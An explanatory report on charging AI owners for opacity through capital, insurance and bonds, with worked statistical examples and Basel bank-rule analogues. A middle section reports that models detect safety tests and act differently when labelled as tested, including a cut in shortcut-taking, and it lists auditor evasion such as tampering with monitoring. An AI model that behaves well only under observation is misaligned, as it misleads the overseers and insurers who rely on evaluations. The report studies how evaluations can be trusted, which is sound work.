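# Pricing AI Opacity: Capital Requirements, Insurance Premiums and Liability Bonds

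## What would it mean to charge for an AI system's opacity?

An opacity charge is extra money that the owner of an AI system would have to hold or pay because outsiders cannot verify how the system will behave. The idea comes from banking and insurance. Banks must keep some of their own money to cover possible losses, and insurers tend to charge more to customers whose risks they cannot judge. Some economists and lawyers now want something similar for AI.

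Suppose two companies each use an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to approve payments to suppliers. Each agent has approved 10,000 payments without sending money to the wrong place. The open company lets outside auditors read the agent's logs and test it on invoices they write themselves. The closed company allows neither. Should the closed company have to keep more money in reserve than the open one?

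The clean records are only weak evidence that the agents are safe. An agent that fails once in a million payments would get through 10,000 of them without a failure 99% of the time, but an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments would still do so about 37% of the time. If each failure costs $1 million and each company makes 10,000 payments a year, the expected loss (the probability of each loss times its size, added up over a year) is $10,000 for the better agent and $1 million for the worse one. The open company's auditors may be able to find out which kind of agent it has, but nobody outside the closed company can check this for its agent.

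### Risky and unverifiable are different things

Opacity, or unverifiability, is the degree to which outsiders cannot verify how an AI system will behave. It is distinct from danger. If one company opens its agent to auditors and they publicly report that it is risky, an insurer can price that risk, and little opacity remains to charge for. Another company's closed agent may well be safer, but outsiders don't know the probability that it will cause harm, a condition economists call ambiguity. The opacity charge is the part of a payment or reserve that the owner owes because of this ambiguity, on top of the best estimate of the expected loss.

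Insurers already say they would charge for ambiguity. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover for 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with $100,000 in claims for each badly damaged home. Two modeling firms either agreed that the probability of damage was 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers would have charged 25% to 30% more for a year's cover when the probability was ambiguous. Some of this increase may reflect a higher estimate of the risk, since the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which by itself justifies a premium 25% higher. Still, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, had found that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure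 insurers) were averse to ambiguity.

These were survey answers, mostly about hazards that insurers have studied for decades. For an AI system, insurers may have no agreed range to start from. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI, calls AI policies nearly impossible to price accurately because the systems are opaque and unpredictable.

### Why outsiders cannot check

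Sometimes nobody, including the developer, understands how the system works. Modern AI models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. A charge does little about this lack of understanding in the short run, because an owner cannot buy an understanding that does not exist. Research toward it would also help every competitor, so each owner has a reason to let the others pay for it.

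Understanding is not always necessary, though. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, distinguish knowing how an agent works from checking what it produced, and argue that safe use requires only the checking. Their examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs: people can confirm that the answer is right without knowing how the machine found it. (This is less comforting for an agent that acts. By the time someone checks a payment, the money may have gone.)

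In other cases the owner understands more than outsiders do and withholds access to the model, its logs or its history of failures. A charge can work quite directly here, because the owner already has the information and will share it once the charge exceeds the value of secrecy. Secrecy has value because access can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Catalini and colleagues favor open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and test, but they grant that openness may make the worst cases of misuse more extreme. Access could instead be limited to a few auditors, bound to confidentiality, who examine the closed company's agent.

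Finally, even if outsiders have full access and run many tests, the tests may not resemble real use. An agent that handles tidy sample invoices can still fall for a clever forgery. Owners can pay for more realistic tests and for monitoring after release, so a charge would help, but only up to a point. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognize a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that does so may give the answers that evaluators expect. Outsiders then learn very little from more tests of the same kind, however much the owner spends on them.

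A charge for opacity gives an AI system's owner an incentive to remove the opacity if the owner can. If nobody can remove it, the charge only builds a reserve, which may still be worth having.

### Capital, insurance and bonds

The money can take three forms, together called financial buffers. A financial buffer is money that someone sets aside or promises in advance to cover losses.

| Buffer | Who puts up the money | Who sets the price | When it pays out | If it is too small |
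|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | The firm's owners | A regulator sets the minimum | When the firm makes losses of any kind | The firm can fail and leave victims unpaid |
| Insurance | An insurer, in return for a premium | The insurer | When a loss falls within the policy's terms | The firm owes the rest, if it has the money |
| Liability bond | The firm or a guarantor | A regulator sets the amount; a guarantor sets its own fee | When the firm causes harm or cannot pay for it | Victims must pursue the firm for the rest |

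A capital requirement is the minimum amount of owners' funds that a regulator makes a firm keep to absorb losses. To set it, bank regulators multiply the value of each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, so a $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50. They also require capital against operational risk, which is the risk of losses from outside events or from failures of processes, people or systems. Losses from a misbehaving AI agent would fit most naturally under operational risk.

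An insurance policy may explicitly cover AI losses (affirmative cover), exclude them (excluded cover) or not mention them (silent cover). With silent cover, the insurer and the customer may argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it.

A liability bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that the firm posts in advance and forfeits if it causes harm or cannot pay for it. It differs from a catastrophe bond, a security whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A bond's trigger is the event that releases the money.

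### The economic case for a charge

The law can already make firms pay for harm by letting victims sue. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to be careful, whether or not anyone can inspect its systems. Adding a charge beforehand therefore needs a further justification.

One answer is that the firm may not have the money. The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* by the legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986). Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a party is judgment-proof, meaning it is too poor to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little.

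The mathematics is short. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *h* the harm, and *y* the firm's assets. Society does best if the firm minimizes

*x + p(x)h*.

If the firm's assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It then takes too little care, and takes even less if it has fewer assets. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. An AI start-up that owns little besides software and runs it on rented computers could easily be in this position.

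By itself, this argument supports only a buffer that grows with potential harm. The link to opacity comes from a later model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), which assumes that the state cannot observe how much care a party takes and so cannot simply order it to take more. If a regulator could see that an AI developer was cutting corners, it could order the developer to stop. Otherwise, its remaining option is to make the developer put money at risk.

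The best kind of buffer also depends on what outsiders can observe. Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person's expected liability is only $1,000. Requiring $500,000 of cover raises the expected liability to $5,000. If the insurer can observe care, it will also cut the premium by $500 for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, whereas an uninsured person would gain only $100 from the same effort. If the insurer cannot observe care, it cannot offer this discount, and the person has less reason to be careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring the person to hold assets.

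That result is awkward for anyone who hopes that insurers will discipline opaque AI systems, because insurance works badly when a system is opaque. Insurers do have remedies, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several, including deductibles, monitoring, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.) *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) adds that software is in one respect easier to supervise than people, because an insurer can require a system to run at a fixed decision threshold, the score at which it acts, and confirm by audit that it does. This seems right for a system with one important setting, but an agent that approves payments can go wrong in many ways that no single setting controls.

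Capital requirements have a weakness too. In Shavell's model, an asset requirement only keeps poorer parties out, and those who remain are no more careful than before. But he points to an earlier model, by Pitchford (1995), in which owners respond to the requirement by putting more of their own money into the firm, which then takes more care.

The owner of an AI system usually knows more about it than the insurer does. If the insurer charges everyone the same average premium, owners of bad systems pay too little and owners of good ones pay too much, so owners of the worst systems buy the most cover, a problem called adverse selection. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar problem among the customers of AI firms, who cannot tell carefully checked work from reckless work and so tend to buy whatever is cheap. A charge that falls when the owner allows an inspection would help to separate good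 systems from bad ones, because owners of good systems would have a reason to open them. Refusal would become a mild warning sign, though its strength would depend on what the owner would lose by allowing inspection, since a careful firm with valuable secrets may refuse as well.

Last comes the incentive to become checkable. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm chooses a budget *B* for verification, and it stops spending where

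*C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L s′(B)*.

The left side is the cost of a slightly larger budget. On the right, *L* is the amount of work the firm gives to AI agents, *s(B)* is the share of that work people can verify, *τ* measures how well the agents' behavior matches what people intended, and *ℓ* is the price the firm actually pays for unverified failures. When *ℓ* is zero, the right side is zero, and the firm verifies as little as it can. Raising *ℓ* raises the budget, but the equation cannot show how large a charge would be needed, or whether firms would spend the money on verification that outsiders can trust.

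### The objection that ignorance is not harm

New systems have no track record, so a charge for what outsiders do not know will fall on new products, including harmless ones, and on small firms that cannot easily raise the money. If the charge keeps a system off the market, the system cannot build the record that would have lowered the charge.

Shavell's later model supports part of this objection. Asset requirements shut out some people whose activity would have done more good than harm, so the best requirement is always smaller than the full harm. Compulsory insurance can also shut out such people, for example when the premium is due before the gains arrive, as is normal for a start-up. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect firms with plenty of capital to gain an advantage, because they can offer guarantees that weaker rivals cannot.

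The obvious reply is to base the charge on what the system could do as well as on how little outsiders know about it. A program that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need a large reserve, even if nobody understands how it works. Similarly, in Shavell's model, an asset requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes any care. But that model assumes the state knows the size of the harm and how its probability varies with care, and both are disputed for an opaque AI system. The objection is therefore much weaker for photo sorters but remains strong for capable, general-purpose agents, where the worst case is large and nobody knows whether it is realistic.

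### Who has proposed it

Trout traces the debate over regulating AI through insurance to a 2021 article by Anat Lior. He favors a narrow mandate requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes. Fewer people have proposed tying the price of insurance to opacity itself. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) comes close by recommending that premiums for a medical AI system adjust to what is known about the system's uncertainty.

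The most explicit version is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), where Catalini and colleagues advise firms that sell AI labor to replace flat fees with a charge for each use, plus a liability premium indexed to how hard the task is to verify. In their model, verification costs more when mistakes take longer to surface and less when the people checking have more experience. A proof that a specialist can check quickly would carry a small premium, while advice on corporate strategy would carry a large one because its flaws may take years to appear.

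This is business advice, and no regulator is involved. The index also depends on the task, not the system, so the open and closed companies in the opening example would start from the same premium. For policymakers, Catalini and colleagues instead suggest compulsory liability insurance or risk-weighted capital for commercial agents above some level of autonomy, in proportion to the agents' scale and potential harm. A full opacity charge would have to combine the two ideas, with a regulator or insurer requiring more from the closed company because it is closed. Catalini and colleagues warn that even their own version needs standardized incident reports and auditable records of what agents did before an underwriter can price the largest losses. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of the most advanced systems at all.

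## How can unverifiable behavior be turned into a number?

Before anyone can charge the closed company more than the open one, someone has to quantify how badly the closed company's agent might behave. The obvious first step is to test it. If the agent goes through many tests without failing, its failure rate is probably low, and we can calculate how low from the number of tests.

### What a clean record proves

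Suppose an agent fails each task with the same probability, *p*, and one failure makes another no more likely. It then passes *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean record is very unlikely, so a tester can reject any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*,

which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

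The closed company in the opening example has 10,000 clean payments, so its bound is 3 failures in 10,000. At 10,000 payments a year and $1 million per failure, that is consistent with an expected loss of up to $3 million a year, so the record doesn't rule out an agent three times as bad as the worse one in that example. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the company would need 3 million clean payments.

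The same bound can put a price on opacity. Suppose agents A and B each handle 100,000 tasks a year, each failure costs $5,000, and each agent has passed 30,000 tests. An underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) credits A with all 30,000 because A's owner let an auditor draw the test cases at random from real work. B's owner wrote the tests and keeps most of them private, so the underwriter credits B with only the 3,000 that it can confirm resemble real use.

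| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Tests the underwriter credits | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures a year at that rate | 10 | 100 |
| Annual loss at that rate | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The $450,000 gap is the opacity charge. Nobody has found fault in B, and B may be the better agent. If its owner opened the other 27,000 tests and they resembled real work, the charge would disappear.

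The weak point is the figure of 3,000, because it depends on someone's judgment of how much each test is worth. Strictly, a test that doesn't resemble real work proves nothing about the work it leaves out. If 1% of B's real tasks are of a kind that never came up in testing (invoices in a foreign currency, say), all 1,000 of those tasks could fail every year, at a cost of $5 million, and B's test record would still be perfect. Crediting B with a tenth of its tests is a practical compromise between assuming that worst case and taking the owner's word. Another underwriter might credit 1,000 tests or 10,000, and B's figure would then be $1.5 million or $150,000.

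### The mean or a high percentile

The 95% bound is deliberately pessimistic. An insurer that charged every customer at the bound would probably collect much more than it paid out, and a competitor could undercut it. The insurer could instead price at the mean, which is the average of the failure rates the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

To compute a mean, the underwriter needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before any tests. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the mean failure rate after *n* clean tests is 1/(*n* + 2). That gives about $17,000 for A and $167,000 for B, so the opacity charge drops to $150,000, a third of what it was.

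A uniform prior is an odd assumption for a commercial product, since it treats an agent that fails most of its tasks as just as likely as one that gets most of them right. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100% and halves the charge again. An underwriter with experience of similar agents might reduce the charge much further. If those agents failed about once in 100,000 tasks, the underwriter could also treat that record as 100,000 tasks' worth of evidence about A and B.

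| Method | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% upper bound | $77,000 | $768,000 | $691,000 |
| 95% upper bound | $50,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean, uniform prior | $17,000 | $167,000 | $150,000 |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | $8,300 | $83,300 | $75,000 |
| Mean, prior from similar agents | $3,850 | $4,850 | $1,000 |

All five rows use the same test results. The amounts differ so much because neither agent has failed a test, so the tests affect only the denominator in the formula for the mean, and the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tests, one of them a failure, so the $17,000 and the $167,000 both depend on a single imaginary failure.

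The ratio between the two owners' payments varies less across the rows than the amounts do. In the first four rows, B's owner pays ten times as much as A's because B has a tenth as many credited tests. A regulator could therefore defend a rule that B's owner should pay more, and roughly how many times more, better than it could defend any particular sum. The ratio falls sharply in the last row, where experience with other agents outweighs what either owner has shown. That is reasonable if B really is like those other agents, but B's owner is withholding the information that would show whether it is.

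Insurers have a use for both kinds of number. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, model an insurer that wants to maximize its expected profit while keeping the probability of ruin below some limit, *θ*. With one trusted forecast, it holds just enough capital that losses exceed it with probability *θ* or less. With several plausible forecasts, the cautious insurer in their model holds enough to meet the limit under every one of them:

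*Z = min{x : P(loss > x) ≤ θ under every plausible forecast}*.

The worst plausible forecast therefore determines the capital, *Z*, but customers pay only the yearly cost of holding it. If an insurer needs $450,000 more capital behind B than behind A, and its investors want a 10% return, B's premium is $45,000 a year higher than A's, on top of any difference in the mean.

Walker and Dietz call the extra cost of not knowing the right forecast an ambiguity load. They separate it from the risk load, which covers bad luck when the probabilities are known. Even if we knew that A fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, about one year in 70 would bring 18 or more failures instead of the expected ten. A pessimistic bound makes sense for a capital requirement because the owner keeps the money if nothing goes wrong. Charging the same $450,000 as a yearly fee would be ten times as expensive.

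### Where the calculation breaks

The bound holds only if failures are independent, the agent does not change, and it behaves the same in tests as in deployment. All three conditions are doubtful for modern AI agents.

Copies of a model share their flaws. A forged invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so an insurer with 1,000 customers on the same model may face 1,000 claims in a week. The expected loss for each customer is unchanged, but the insurer can no longer count on customers without claims to offset those with them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of underlying models account for over 80% of deployments. (Trout and three of the other contributors work for AIUC, the AI insurance company.) Similar tests can also be less informative. If A's 30,000 tests were 300 invoices, each reworded 100 times, they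 might provide little more evidence than 300 tests would. The bound would then be one failure in 100, and A's figure would be $5 million.

Updates are another difficulty, because the old tests measured the old version. If the underwriter carried over only a tenth of A's credit after an update, A's figure would rise from $50,000 to $500,000, the same as B's, until someone repeated the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and calls for findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Insurers cannot rely on claims histories either. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, too fast for models built from past losses. They suggest using scores from regular performance tests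 instead, as "quasi-actuarial" data, which makes the quality of the tests even more important.

The calculation is least reliable when a model can tell a test from real work, because extra tests don't help. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. AISI separately found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real deployment data.

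Suppose an underwriter threw out every run in which an agent raised the question of whether it was being tested. At a rate of 96%, only 1,200 of A's 30,000 tests would remain. The bound would be one failure in 400, and A's figure would rise to $1.25 million. This is probably too harsh, because the insurer's concern is how much the behavior changes. A model may raise the question and then behave just as it would have anyway, and it may also raise it during real work.

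There is a little evidence that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. An underwriter who saw only the labeled runs of Fable 5.2 would have underestimated the rate of shortcuts about fivefold. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

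In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed what the model did. Insurers need that estimate to price risk from staged tests. If a developer published the failure rate with and without signs of a test, an insurer could use the ratio to correct the test results. The insurer could also skip staged tests and have auditors check a random sample of the agent's real work afterwards. The model would then have no test to recognize, but the insurer would learn of a failure only after someone had suffered the loss.

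### A scale of verifiability

The underwriter in the example had to guess how much B's tests were worth. A shared scale of how closely outsiders have examined a system would make that less arbitrary. Brundage and colleagues propose one for developers of the most advanced models, with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. (The paper's many contributors include employees of AIUC and Exona Lab, which have a commercial interest in AI insurance or risk ratings.)

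| Level | What auditors get | What they can confirm | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of outside access to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Standard tests find no dangerous abilities, and the documents show no glaring gaps | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the system's internals, with sample logs, past incidents and staff interviews | The company ran its own tests as it described, and the model in use is the one the auditors examined | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
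| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | There are no large undisclosed training runs, and earlier findings still hold | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks down to the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

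For the worked example, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors run some tests of their own but largely rely on the company's claims for the rest. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that customers get the same model that was tested, and look for signs that it behaves differently under evaluation. An underwriter would have a good reason to credit B's other 27,000 tests only after these checks. AAL-3 would help with updates, since certificates at that level lapse when something important changes. Even an AAL-3 audit could miss a flaw that many companies' models share.

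The levels are only ranked, so somebody would still have to decide how much credit each one earns. A high level also doesn't guarantee a good result, since auditors may conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The opacity charge should then fall while the expected loss rises, and the owner may well pay more in total. This gives owners of bad systems a reason to keep auditors out.

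Cost is a further obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. B's owner would not spend $1 million to avoid a $450,000 fee. If the owner had ten customers with the same exposure, the fees would total $4.5 million and the audit would be worth buying. But if the $4.5 million were a reserve that cost 10% a year to hold, the owner would pay only $450,000 a year, and the audit would again be a bad deal. A charge that looks large may therefore be too small to persuade an owner to allow an audit.

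In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and the top two levels possibly during 2027. For now, a charge based on the scale would mostly separate owners who allow limited or moderate audits from owners who allow none.

### What insurers charge when they don't know the odds

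Insurers priced poorly understood risks long before AI agents existed, and several surveys show how. Kunreuther and colleagues describe the one most relevant to AI, which went to 1,165 American actuaries, 463 of whom gave valid answers. In one scenario, a manufacturer wanted to insure 100,000 computers against the failure of a component that cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that the experts agreed on the probability of failure. Others got the same best estimate but read that the experts disagreed widely and were very uncertain. The failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, in which case all the components would fail or none would.

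When failures were independent and had a 1% probability, the median price per computer was about $1.05 if the probability was known and $2.00 if it was ambiguous. When failures were perfectly correlated, the median was about $1.22 with a known probability and $11 with an ambiguous one. The table gives the ratio of the price under ambiguity to the price under a known probability, for each probability in the survey.

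| Probability of failure | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 9 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2 |

Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact ratios are imprecise. Still, ambiguity raised prices most when the probability of loss was low and every unit failed together. This pattern is discouraging for AI because a well-tested agent that runs on a widely used model has both features.

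The correlated case is also better evidence that actuaries dislike ambiguity itself. When failures are independent, uncertainty about the rate makes the total loss harder to predict, so any cautious insurer would charge somewhat more. When all the components fail or none do, only the average probability should matter, and the scenarios gave the same best estimate. The ninefold increase therefore means that the actuaries either disliked not knowing the probability or did not believe the estimate. Six other actuaries, all of whom had received versions with ambiguous probabilities, returned the questionnaire and said they would refuse to insure the risks at all.

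Underwriters added less to their prices. Kunreuther and colleagues received 171 questionnaires from 43 of the 190 insurance companies they approached. For a leaking underground storage tank with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, the average price was $17,500 when the probability and the size of the loss were both known. It rose to $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous and to $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain as well. For an earthquake, where the underwriters may have felt more confident, an ambiguous probability added only about 20%.

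Among reinsurers, an ambiguous probability raised prices by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, but only 123 of 1,390 replied, so the researchers also interviewed some reinsurers. Preliminary results suggested that reinsurers would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, though perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing something important or couldn't tell how good the information was. An AI agent that is only new might therefore get expensive cover, while the owner of a closed agent, who knows things the insurer doesn't, may get no offer and so have no premium to which an opacity charge could be added.

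Experts who are uncertain about a risk may agree on a range (imprecise ambiguity) or give exact figures that contradict each other (conflict ambiguity). *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries and found that they charged more when estimates were ambiguous, and most when they conflicted.

The later American survey by Cabantous and colleagues did not clearly confirm the difference. Overall, its 80 insurers would have charged 4.5% more for conflicting estimates than for a shared range, a gap that could be due to chance. They would have charged more for conflicting estimates of hurricanes and floods, though this could also be chance, and 8.3% less for conflicting estimates of house fires. It is hard to base a rule on these results, because an owner whose evaluators disagree might or might not pay more than one whose evaluators share a vague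 opinion. If disagreement did raise the price, owners would have a reason to hire just one evaluator.

### Does the extra charge measure anything about the system?

The hypothetical houses in the American survey stayed the same from one version to the next. Only the experts' advice changed, and the premiums changed with it. Insurers were also reacting to the advisers. With conflicting estimates for house fires, 44% agreed that at least one of the modeling firms had not done its work very well, compared with 15% when the firms agreed on a precise figure. The reaction was far from universal, too. Only 41 of the 80 insurers charged more for both kinds of ambiguity than for a known probability, and 16 did so for one kind. (Each insurer saw a different hazard in each version, so these individual comparisons are rough.)

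A loading of this sort partly reflects the insurer's comfort. Some of the actuaries wrote down their methods. One divided the expected loss by 0.7 and rounded up. Another multiplied it by 1.25 and labeled the increase "Conf factor," presumably for confidence. Such a factor is the same after 3,000 tests as after 30,000, so an owner cannot reduce it by supplying evidence. Loadings may also be added more than once, since Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may not realize that the actuary's price already includes an adjustment. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25%, the customer would pay nearly double.

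Opacity is a relationship between a system and the people trying to judge it, so a charge for opacity should depend on what those people know as well as on the system. The $450,000 in the worked example does. It differs from the actuary's flat 25% because B's owner can reduce it by revealing more, but doing so might show that some of the hidden tests were failures. The owner's choice is informative because lowering the charge requires taking that risk.

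To find out whether higher charges actually go to worse systems, an insurer would have to compare the loadings it set with loss records from the failures that followed, across many agents and several years. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, which would be a first step toward such a comparison.

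## Where do bank capital rules already charge for what cannot be checked?

Bank supervisors face a problem similar to the underwriter's, because a large bank knows more about its loans and trades than any supervisor does and would usually prefer to hold less capital against them. For some risks, supervisors let the bank estimate its capital needs with an internal model, but the requirement rises if the model fails certain tests or the bank cannot supply the evidence to run them.

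These capital rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for national regulators to adopt. Its framework includes a standardized approach, a set of formulas that are the same for every bank. A bank that loses permission to use its own model has to use these formulas instead, which often produce a higher capital requirement.

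### Counting the days a forecast was wrong

The simplest test, backtesting, applies to banks' trading. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to forecast each day a loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, and the supervisor raises the bank's capital multiplier if there are five or more.

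The table shows the effect on a bank whose model implies $100 million of capital before the multiplier. The last two columns, which are not in the rule, give the chance of each result for an accurate model and for an optimistic one whose forecast is too low on 2% of days, if exceptions on different days are independent.

| Exceptions in a year | Multiplier | Capital | Accurate model | Optimistic model |
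|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $150 million | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | $170 million to $192 million | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $200 million | 0.02% | 3% |

A bank using the optimistic model has a 44% chance of avoiding any penalty, so a year of daily results is fairly weak evidence of a model's accuracy. The Basel Committee accepts that an accurate model can fall in the middle row, which is presumably why the charge there rises in small steps. With ten or more exceptions, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may forbid the bank to use the model.

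Most of this charge is for inaccurate forecasts, but part of it is for opacity. A day on which the bank cannot calculate its forecast or its profit or loss counts as an exception, just as a day of unexpected losses does. A regulator could treat gaps in an AI agent's logs the same way, so that the owner would gain nothing by losing the logs of a bad day.

Backtesting works because trading produces a result every day. It is nearly useless for rare losses, as the Basel Committee acknowledges in its rules on the risk that a bond issuer or other debtor defaults. Those rules require a bank to estimate the loss it should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. No bank has enough records to test that estimate directly, so the rules rely on stress tests and hypothetical scenarios. The same limit would apply to AI. A regulator could count an agent's mistaken payments, but could not realistically observe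 the agent for long enough to learn how likely it is to empty the account.

### Prices that too few people have seen

A trading model uses risk factors, the market prices and rates that affect the value of the bank's positions. Some, such as the dollar-euro exchange rate, can be observed all day. Others relate to bonds that rarely trade, so the bank may be guessing their values.

The Basel Committee lets a bank keep a risk factor in its main model only if the bank can find enough real prices for it. The bank needs either at least 24 in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 in the past 12 months. Only one price a day counts. A real price can come from the bank's own trade, a verifiable trade between independent parties, or a quote that someone was committed to honour. The bank's own valuation doesn't count. If the prices come from a data vendor, an auditor must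 check the vendor, and a supervisor who finds the audit unsatisfactory can stop the bank from using the data.

The bank must remove a factor that fails this test from its main model and hold capital against it separately. It works out how much it would lose on that factor in a stress scenario at least as severe as the one used for the main model. The scenario must assume that the bank needs at least 20 days to exit the position, whereas the main model assumes 10 days for the most easily traded factors. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss, which for a $10 million holding of an obscure bond is the full $10 million.

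This is much closer to an opacity charge than backtesting is. The bank must hold extra capital because there is too little outside evidence about the obscure bond, even if nobody has shown that the bond is dangerous and the bank has no way of producing more evidence. The rule allows some relief when trading largely stops across a whole market, but supervisors must not let the relief reduce any bank's capital requirement.

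Before a bank can count prices, it must decide which ones to group together. Interest rates, for example, vary with the length of the loan, and a bank can sort them into wide or narrow groups. Wide groups easily collect enough prices but blur real differences. Narrower groups are more accurate, but some may have too few prices to pass. The owner of an AI agent would have the same choice when sorting its tests. A single "invoices" category could hide the fact that none of its thousands of tests involved a foreign currency. The Basel rules discourage very wide groups by requiring a bank that designs its own groups to use them in another test too, where blurring those differences counts against the bank.

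### Comparing the model with the bank's own accounts

The other test, profit-and-loss attribution, compares two calculations of the same day's result for each trading desk (a team that handles one kind of business). The desk's pricing systems revalue the previous evening's positions at today's prices. The risk model does the same with fewer risk factors and simpler formulas. If the model leaves out something important, the two results will diverge.

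The bank compares 250 days of results in two ways. It ranks the days from worst to best under each calculation and measures how well the rankings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It also finds the share of days at or below each level of profit or loss under each calculation, and records the largest difference between the two shares at any level.

A desk passes if the rankings have a correlation above 0.80 and the largest difference is below 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the difference is above 0.12, and the bank must then use the standardized approach for that desk. The desk cannot return to the model until it passes this test and has met its backtesting limits over the past 12 months. If a desk falls between passing and failing, the bank keeps the model but must hold extra capital equal to a fraction of the gap between the standardized requirement and the model's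 lower one. The fraction depends on how much of the bank's business is on these desks.

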